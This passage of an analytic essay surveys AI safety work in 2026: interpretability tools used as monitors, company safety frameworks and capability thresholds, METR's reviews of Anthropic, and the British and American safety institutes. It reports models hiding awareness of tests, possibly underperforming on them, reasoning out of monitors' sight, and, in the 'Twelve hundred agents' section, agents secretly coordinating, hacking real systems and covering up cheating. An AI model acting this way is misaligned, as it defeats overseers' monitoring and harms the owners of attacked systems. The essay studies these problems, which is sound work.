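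One reason was that other ways of monitoring models were getting worse. Companies rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason was a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Investigators wanted to know what a model was thinking when it acted, and the interpretability team was the obvious group to ask.

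Lindsey also judges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this translation. One copy of the model turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second copy predicts the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the prediction is accurate, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

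The training doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A linear probe could have detected this if someone had thought to train one, but the new tool doesn't require anyone to guess the concept beforehand. Researchers can use it to learn roughly what a model is thinking about at some point, but they learn much less about how the model got there.

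According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Interpretability work at Anthropic mainly produced papers a few years ago, but it is now partly operational.

The rest of the company was moving the same way. Three days before Lindsey's update, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow. The announcement can't have caused the shift that Lindsey dates to the previous year, but the same worries probably motivated both.

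### Neurons again

Meanwhile, the case for the ambitious aim had become stronger, and much of the new evidence came from outside the big companies. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. They then traced circuits directly through the neurons. This weakened the argument for autoencoders, which researchers had adopted because they thought neurons were too tangled to use.

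In October Cammarata, by then at the interpretability startup Goodfire, went further and argued that superposition had been a misreading, one he had shared. He said that what looked like arbitrary mixing was mostly generalisation. The famous cat-and-car neuron, for example, detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In a language model, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to fire for "diy", and later for the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

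Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to nearly all. In language models, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because they can have different functions.

| Network | What researchers counted | Result |
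|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, from a sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Improved InceptionV1, 2026 | Easily interpretable neurons in the last layer | 99–100% |

The GPT-2 XL figures come closest to a fair comparison because the model is the same, but both the tools and the standard changed. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against reading the essay as a jump from 1.7% to 90% on one scale. Cammarata himself treats the 90% as a rough guide that depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron fires strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, and someone has to judge whether those count as one thing.

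A clever person can find a link between almost any two objects, and Cammarata had looked at the cat-and-car images hundreds of times before he saw the V. The best protection against finding unity everywhere is to check whether a description predicts anything. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this at Goodfire in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, and found that short descriptions predict how neurons behave. They also compared neurons with random directions in the network.

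Anthropic published related findings on November 23 in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the evangelist John. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output, which connects inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

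In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", and thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. He also told Hindustan Times that understanding some of what a neuron does is far from a guarantee. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different, even part of a plan to take over the world, when it fires together with one for socks.

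Cammarata, by contrast, expects understanding to compound as in a crossword, where each answer constrains the others. On this view, understanding a whole network may be easier than isolating a single vague concept such as deception. He calls the strongest version, that this compounding might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative. He and Nanda disagree mainly about whether explanations of single neurons add up to an explanation of the network, and counting clean neurons can't settle that question.

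testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a further problem by going back to the original reasons for the research. In 2021 Anthropic's researchers hoped that reverse engineering might help people anticipate safety problems in models that didn't exist yet. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may fail on an unusual prompt, and unusual prompts are where people most need the warning.

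### Was the aim dropped too early?

Google DeepMind's best evidence in 2025 was about sparse autoencoders, but the team drew a conclusion about ambitious reverse engineering in general. If Cammarata is right, that conclusion was too broad. Researchers had spent years building tools to separate tangled representations that were mostly not tangled, and the failure of those tools is weak evidence that networks can't be understood. Something similar may have happened when MIRI gave up on agent foundations.

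By the team's own standard, though, the neuron findings don't yet justify going back. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoders were in March 2025. But they steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in a model. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead, which a test of the model's answers could easily miss. DeepMind's decision was sensible given the evidence in 2025, but the case for reopening it is stronger now.

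Outsiders kept pursuing the aim, but they had ties to AI labs. Cammarata had done his earlier work at OpenAI and, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, had left the subject pessimistic about its future. Shone worked on the neuron posts in Anthropic's own fellowship programme. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that another group of fellows was still developing sparse autoencoders in June 2026. The number of conference papers on interpretability kept rising while their share of safety research fell. Interpretability research therefore doesn't seem to have narrowed, even though two of its most important teams changed their priorities.

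Goodfire has commercial pressures of its own. IBTimes UK reports that investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. It publishes work that it labels fundamental, including a study of whether sparse autoencoders capture the geometry of a network's representations, alongside applied tools for debugging training data and detecting when a model identifies a likely test. In November it agreed to place researchers inside OpenAI. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their main job is to monitor and debug training runs. A startup can pursue an unfashionable question for a while, but its customers will mostly pay for the same work Anthropic now wants from its own team.

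Anthropic's 18-month horizon is harder to defend on scientific grounds alone. It rests partly on the research judgement that complete understanding is a long way off and that text-based tools already work. It also rests on a forecast that dangerous behaviour will need catching soon, and Anthropic influences how soon because it builds some of the models. A university team with the same evidence could reasonably give the ambitious programme ten years, because it would have no incidents of its own to explain and no product to monitor.

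The 18-month horizon may still be reasonable. If models are already attacking real systems, someone has to find out why, and Anthropic has access that nobody else has. But while the disappointing results were probably enough to end the reliance on sparse autoencoders, they don't explain the time limit. DeepMind's team had turned away from the ambitious aim a year earlier without setting such a deadline, and Lindsey announced the limit ten days after Anthropic had published evidence that made the old aim look easier.

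The old aim may soon fit within the limit. Cammarata wants AI agents to run the experiments, and if they can explain millions of neurons, a useful map of a whole network might take less than 18 months. The team would then have to divide its time between checking the map and maintaining monitors. Regulators are unlikely to press for the map, since they rely mostly on tests of how models behave.

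## Capability tests and company safety frameworks

Nobody knows how to show that a powerful AI system is safe. It is easier to test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and to promise precautions if it could. Researchers call such a test a dangerous-capability evaluation. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking the results of these tests to the safeguards it will apply.

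Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels, much as biologists sort laboratories by the germs they handle, and committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. This shifted the question from whether a system was safe to whether it had crossed a threshold, which people could agree to test even if they disagreed about safety. Someone who thought AI would never help anyone build a weapon could still promise to act if a test showed otherwise, because they would expect never to have to.

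### One threshold, step by step

The threshold for biological weapons shows how a company turns a fear into a rule, and how much it has to assume to do so.

1. The feared harm is an attack that kills a great many people. Starting from a named harm assumes that people already know which catastrophes to look for.
2. Nobody can test for an attack, so researchers measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives to someone who already has ordinary resources such as a search engine. This assumes that would-be attackers mainly lack know-how, and not laboratory skill, materials or the will to do it.
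3. In an uplift trial, some volunteers write a plan with the model's help and others write one without it. If experts give the first group 50 marks out of 100 and the second group 25, the uplift is 2. The trial assumes that marks for a written plan predict success in a laboratory, that the volunteers resemble attackers, and that the model does its best.
4. The company chooses a result that will trigger stricter rules. This assumes that it has drawn the line in the right place and will admit it when a model crosses.
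5. The stricter rules bring in safeguards, mainly filters that block dangerous conversations and better protection against theft of the model. This assumes that the filters work and that somebody will notice if they stop.

Several of these assumptions already face problems. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic acknowledges models may recognise a test and deliberately underperform on it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company had a model look for signs of this in 1,000 randomly chosen test transcripts. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi objected that this check depends on the tested model revealing its intention in reasoning that people can read, which is likely to stop working when it matters most.

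The triggers in these frameworks have turned out to be less automatic than they look. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It did something similar in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came close to a threshold for autonomous research. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns*, the company chose extra scrutiny rather than argue about whether the model had formally crossed the threshold. Both decisions were cautious, but they rested on the company's judgement rather than a clear test result.

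The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter, which it had not noticed at the time, and later revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk. This is embarrassing, but it also counts in favour of written frameworks. Outsiders could recognise the gap as a failure because Anthropic had stated what the filter was for.

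Test results have also changed what companies do. Claude Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into software that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* calls this the first such decision since OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. Companies still have a lot of discretion, however. OpenAI put Astra in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, yet thezvi's *AI #181* noted in August that the model was still on track for a wide release.

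### From company policy to law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more companies promised to do the same, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The frameworks differ in name and structure, but *Whose Safety?* observes that they converge on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

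Legislators then wrote company safety frameworks into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As Stelling and colleagues explain, a provider can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

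California's legal definition of catastrophic risk is the best evidence that measurement increased the field's influence over how problems are framed. In 2022, the White House's blueprint listed protection from discrimination alongside safety as one of five principles for AI. Three years later, California defined catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that an AI commits without real supervision, and AI that escapes its developer's control. A fairly small community had worried about these dangers for years before they were written into the law of the state where most of the leading companies are based.

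Argument alone had not got the researchers' ideas into law. MIRI got a hearing in the US Senate in 2023, but no legislature took up its call to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Frameworks came with tests, documents and deadlines, which a legislator can write into a bill. Carol Weiss expected officials to use research directly mainly when it fitted decisions they had already framed, but here the researchers' own framing entered the statute through the operational work on tests and frameworks.

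Public alarm after ChatGPT helps explain why legislators acted, but not why they settled on these particular dangers, since the public was also worried about jobs, cheating and fake images. Company influence is a more serious rival explanation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The law also leaves the important choices to companies, which write the thresholds they must then follow.

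Companies that can be fined for breaking their safety promises have a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, says that Anthropic was the first to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that the framework contains nothing binding on models the company uses internally. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

The frameworks were vague from the start. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most frameworks leave room for discretion with phrases like "as appropriate", and several measure risk against what competitors are doing,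 which would let companies lower their standards together. SaferAI chose the criteria, and the scores reflect whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Even so, a court would probably struggle to enforce a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

Safety researchers therefore won the argument over which harms count, but companies still mostly decide how much of each harm is too much.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

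In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which no longer committed it to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. The new version kept the procedures around that commitment, requiring the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, maintain a public plan for improving safety, and get approval from senior executives and its governing bodies for big advances in capability.

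Amodei gave flexibility as his reason, and a unilateral pause also fitted badly with his wider strategy. Anthropic aims to start a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful development is possible and others have to match it. He argues that this works far better if the company is at the frontier, where it would not stay for long if it paused alone. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should have to do. It also distinguishes a model's total risk from the risk it adds when competitors have similar models.

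Critics replied that people had made important decisions relying on the old promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that if Anthropic was in the lead and still did not meet the rules it recommended for everyone, its experiment in self-governance had largely failed. Another critic drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's doubts that it could accurately measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause.

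That last criticism points to two causes. Competition made the promise harder to keep, and imprecise tests made it hard to know when the promise applied. The imprecision is a scientific failure that could lead researchers to abandon a method without any outside pressure. But better tests would not have removed the competitive pressure, and a company that only distrusted its tests could have kept the promise and set a more cautious threshold.

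Anthropic did delay training its next model later in the year, by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so the company chose to pause without a model having reached a capability threshold. Meanwhile, the idea of a compulsory stop has moved from company policy to politics. In June 2026 Amodei publicly called for the government to have the power to block releases, which is closer to what the early theorists wanted than anything in Anthropic's own policy.

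### What a clean test record can prove

Tests are much better at finding a dangerous ability than at proving that a model has no dangerous aims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no behavioural test can rule out a hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

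The point is easy to put in terms of probability. If a model with a hidden aim recognises every test and behaves well, then

P(pass | hidden aim) = P(pass | no hidden aim) = 1

and an examiner who sees a pass should be exactly as suspicious as before. The argument is weaker if the model sometimes slips. Suppose that it gives itself away in one test out of a hundred and that the slips are independent. Its chance of getting through 500 tests is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so 500 clean results would be good evidence. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, which makes the slips far from independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a mild version of the problem, since it misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

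Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a capability is present and for measuring bias. To detect hidden aims, they also want evidence from inside the model, including from linear probes, the simple classifiers that outperformed sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They acknowledge the objection that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe, but argue that several kinds of internal evidence would be harder to game than one.

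Their survey of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments is less convincing than the argument, as five of its rows show. For each instrument, they compared the model access that its accepted evidence assumes with the access that outside testers routinely get. Green means that testers already have enough access, amber that a special arrangement could close the gap, and red that no widely available method could. They rated three instruments red, sixteen amber and one partly green, and one has no rating.

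| Instrument | Evidence it assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Behaviour and documents | Red |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Behaviour | Amber |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behaviour | Green/amber |
| UAE AI strategy | None listed | Amber |

SB 53 and Article 55 assume the same evidence but get different colour ratings. Outside testers can already observe a model's behaviour, so by the stated rule the Council of Europe's convention should be green. The ratings seem to depend instead on whether the evidence could support the most ambitious claim someone might read into the law. For SB 53, that claim comes from Seth and Sankarapu themselves. They describe a requirement to report how the developer assessed catastrophic risk, and infer from it a demand to show that models have no hidden objectives.

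Seth and Sankarapu count four red rows in their text, apparently because they count SB 1047 twice, but their table has three. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text. They also write that SB 53 dropped its predecessor's civil penalties, although Stelling and colleagues cite the section that sets fines of up to $1 million.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Governments in many places rely on tests and documents, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that this may be deliberate, since regulators in other industries often cannot verify outcomes and so check a company's procedures instead. The survey doesn't show that governments have demanded proof about AI systems' hidden aims, but companies have started to make claims about those aims without being asked.

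### An outside review of Anthropic's claims

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) said that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly against dangerous misuse by people, and offered its assessment of misaligned AI as practice for possible future obligations. By the following summer, such assessments had become a regular part of the company's reporting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments that tried to produce misaligned models, how the company trained its current models, and tests. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

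METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

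METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic was not simply seeking approval if it let METR publish this finding. The finding is still awkward for Anthropic, because reassurance that depends on limited capability will stop holding as models improve.

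About two weeks later, METR suggested that this might already be happening. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which could let models improve faster than anyone can check them. By August, the company's best tests for this had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

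According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.3 to 3 times, a range too wide to show whether a company has crossed a threshold that falls within it. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous report, making it harder for outsiders to follow.

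METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and promises METR staff nearly the same access as employees. But the company decides whether to give that access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with the stricter independence of bank examiners.

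Even so, the review had an effect Weiss would have recognised. Mother Jones calls METR's November report the most influential new evidence behind the safety community's growing alarm. The fear that AI would improve itself faster than people could respond is one of the oldest in the field, and for decades it rested on argument. Researchers doing operational work put a rough number on it and gave people outside the field a reason to discuss it again.

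### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of a research model's hacking ability. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI's inquiry described the models as coordinating as a "collective".

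Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that they communicated secretly, violated instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up cheating. That behavior is probably enough for a safety threshold, because a rule about hacking ability should apply whether or not the hacker has anything like a will.

Existing thresholds covered the incident only in part. Companies had thresholds for cyberattacks, and a model that can break into a real company's systems is relevant to them however many copies are running. But frameworks generally set limits for what a model can do, and one model can run as 1,200 agents. Suppose that each agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out of its test environment. A test of one agent would almost certainly find nothing. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that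 at least one gets out is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

and if the agents can communicate, one discovery is enough for all of them. These numbers are invented, but they show why a safe result for one agent says little about a crowd. Delaney and colleagues' survey had found no company papers on multi-agent safety, though partly because of how it searched.

METR's *June 2026 progress report*, published the month before the incident, describes the current standard as an assessment of a single model at its public release. That timing was also wrong for this case, because OpenAI hadn't released the model that attacked Hugging Face. The report describes regular assessments of a whole company as more promising. Such an assessment could have covered how many agents OpenAI ran at once, what connected them and who was monitoring them.

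A framework also assumes that testing is harmless, since its safeguards come only after the test result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards used in released versions. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth only while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

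Companies could extend their frameworks to groups of agents by testing many agents together and setting safeguards for the test itself. But they would first have needed a way to notice that groups mattered. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet listed. This is the area where focusing on thresholds most narrows the questions people ask.

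### Harms without a threshold

Most frameworks leave out discrimination, although it is a widely listed risk. *Whose Safety?* objects that companies have no threshold for acting when their models systematically disadvantage Black users in housing, employment or criminal justice. The two exceptions it names are NVIDIA's framework, which requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

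Silva and Oduro argue that this omission spreads into research because frameworks decide which evaluations companies build, which in turn affect what researchers can get funded and published. This is plausible, but their own data do not show it happening, because safety papers mentioned harm to people about as rarely before most of the frameworks existed as afterward.

Defenders of the short list can reply that a narrow scope makes rules enforceable. A company can't stop a release for every possible harm, and a rule that tries to cover everything gives a regulator nothing definite to check. This argument has some merit, because a threshold suits a danger that is absent until a model gains some new ability, such as useful help with a weapon. Bias is present to some degree in every model, so a single threshold might cover all of them or none. Courts can also apply existing discrimination law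 to a company that uses AI to choose tenants or employees.

But the reply is weak if "enforceable" means "testable". Seth and Sankarapu judge that behavioural tests can measure bias well enough but cannot measure hidden objectives. Singapore's AI Verify, the only instrument in their survey with a partly green rating, earned it by testing for things like robustness and demographic bias. Catastrophic-risk frameworks, meanwhile, all scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate. If ease of enforcement had decided which harms the frameworks cover, discrimination would have been among the first included.

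The better explanation is that the frameworks grew out of a community that cared most about catastrophe, and lawmakers then adopted its list of dangers. The EU's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so European regulators have a legal basis for asking about more than the three usual dangers. Companies have less reason to address other harms voluntarily. Cohere, one of the two companies whose frameworks included discrimination, came last in the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, whose criteria assess how companies manage catastrophic risk.

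## The British and American safety institutes

A government laboratory does not sell chatbots, so it could study harms that companies have little reason to look for. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023. Both were first called the AI Safety Institute, and both governments have since dropped "safety" from the name. The British institute has taken up new subjects, including some of the most theoretical in the field. The American institute has kept the same small budget through two name changes, and in June 2026 Trump administration officials told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tests.

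### Access by invitation

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that year, according to a profile in the Indian Express first written for the New York Times. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. Kore and Dhawan write in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that he also got them to promise the government access to their most advanced models before release.

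The institute still depends on such promises. It can't compel a company to hand over a model or stop a release, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best models. Its staff mostly attack a model from outside, report what they find, and leave the company to fix the problems. In one recent test, they needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Indian Express says the staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested.

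Britain's AI Security Institute needs people whom AI companies also want to hire. Its salaries below the most senior level go up to £145,000 a year, and some of its staff turned down company packages worth millions. It says it had about 30 technical researchers in mid-2024 and now has more than 100. The government has backed it with £360 million in total. Mint's *AI oversight* gives its annual budget as about £66 million and calls the institute the best-funded body of its kind in the world.

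The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency best known for measurement standards. It too works through voluntary agreements. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* puts its initial budget, in March 2024, at $10 million. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it was still $10 million a year in November 2026, about an eighth of the British figure. The United States therefore spends far less than Britain on testing the leading AI companies' products, even though most of those companies are American and few are British.

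At first the two institutes did similar work. NIST lists a joint test of a model before its release, along with draft guidelines for developers. The American institute also had a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to advise it on measuring AI safety.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described its staff as scientists working on the most serious emerging risks. He said they were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination."

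His department was blunter, stating that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (GovInsider, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*). Yet Kyle insisted that the work "won't change" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*), and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025).

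Hogarth was only partly right. Kore and Dhawan, drawing on press reports, list changes that the institute made to its public material. It changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" and removed references to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and harming individual welfare. Among the things it would evaluate, it replaced public accountability with keeping the public safe and secure. Unequal treatment had therefore been part of the institute's official description of the problem, whether or not many of its staff worked on it.

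These edits are good evidence that the framing of the problem changed, but poor evidence that the research did. Showing that the research narrowed would require knowing how many people at the institute studied bias before 2025 and what they did afterwards. The clearest change in the research was the addition of a team on the criminal misuse of AI. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would look at fraud and child sexual abuse as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

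The oldest worry in AI safety remained part of the institute's work. Kyle said in Munich that its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and a minister warned parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government could have left this out if it had wanted only a conventional security laboratory.

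Kyle excluded bias on the grounds that scientists are not politicians and should not act like them. This argument has some merit, because people disagree about what fair treatment requires. But British law already defines discrimination, so a scientist could measure whether a model treats two groups of tenants differently without inventing a definition. Deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much also requires a political judgement, yet the government asked the institute to measure that help.

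Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, warned that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was more worried about the British institute's new partnership with a defence ministry laboratory, arguing that using advanced AI in defence creates its own security risks.

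Politics is a likelier reason for dropping work on bias than a lack of progress. No evidence here suggests that researchers were getting nowhere, and nobody in the government argued that the work had failed. A few days earlier, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety", and Fortune considered Kyle's message very similar. The timing doesn't prove that the British government was trying to please the American one, since Britain also had its own plan for economic growth through AI.

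### Mathematics and persuasion

Kore and Dhawan wrongly predicted that the new remit would leave no room to consider AI's long-term effects. In May 2025, three months after the renaming, the institute published a research agenda that included AI systems acting autonomously and AI's influence on people. It now lists safeguards, alignment and control among the solutions it wants to develop.

In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The fund opened with £15 million, about twice the American institute's annual budget, and offered grants of up to £1 million. By early 2026 new contributors, including OpenAI, had helped raise the total to about £27 million. The call for proposals included experiments on current models and theoretical work in computational complexity, game theory, learning theory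 and cryptography. The funding totals combine theory and experiments, so they don't show what share went to theorists.

MIRI had parted with its agent foundations team a year earlier. A fund for complexity theorists doesn't restore that programme, because most of them don't study agents that have to reason about themselves. Still, a security agency was paying mathematicians to study questions about AI systems that might be much more capable than today's, and these questions had no immediate use to the police or the intelligence services. In this case, government adoption widened the range of theoretical work, even after the name change that critics expected to narrow it.

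The institute's research on persuasion covered a subject that Kyle seemed to have ruled out. In a study published in *Science*, its researchers and their colleagues had nearly 77,000 people talk to AI models about political issues. The models could change people's opinions. Extra training and different instructions made the models more persuasive, largely by getting them to include more factual claims, but these methods also tended to make them less accurate.

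The persuasion study's findings matter to anyone deciding what a chatbot may say before an election, though it is not research on freedom of speech in the narrow sense. The study also shows that an institute focused on measurement can study harm to a society as well as harm from a weapon. It relied on human subjects, which is rare for safety papers at major AI conferences.

Other research examines whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, which would make the institute's results less reliable. This is a practical concern, but it also raises the conceptual question of what good test results can prove.

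### Shut out in September

In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called the country's access to unreleased models "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April, Britain's safety institute was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

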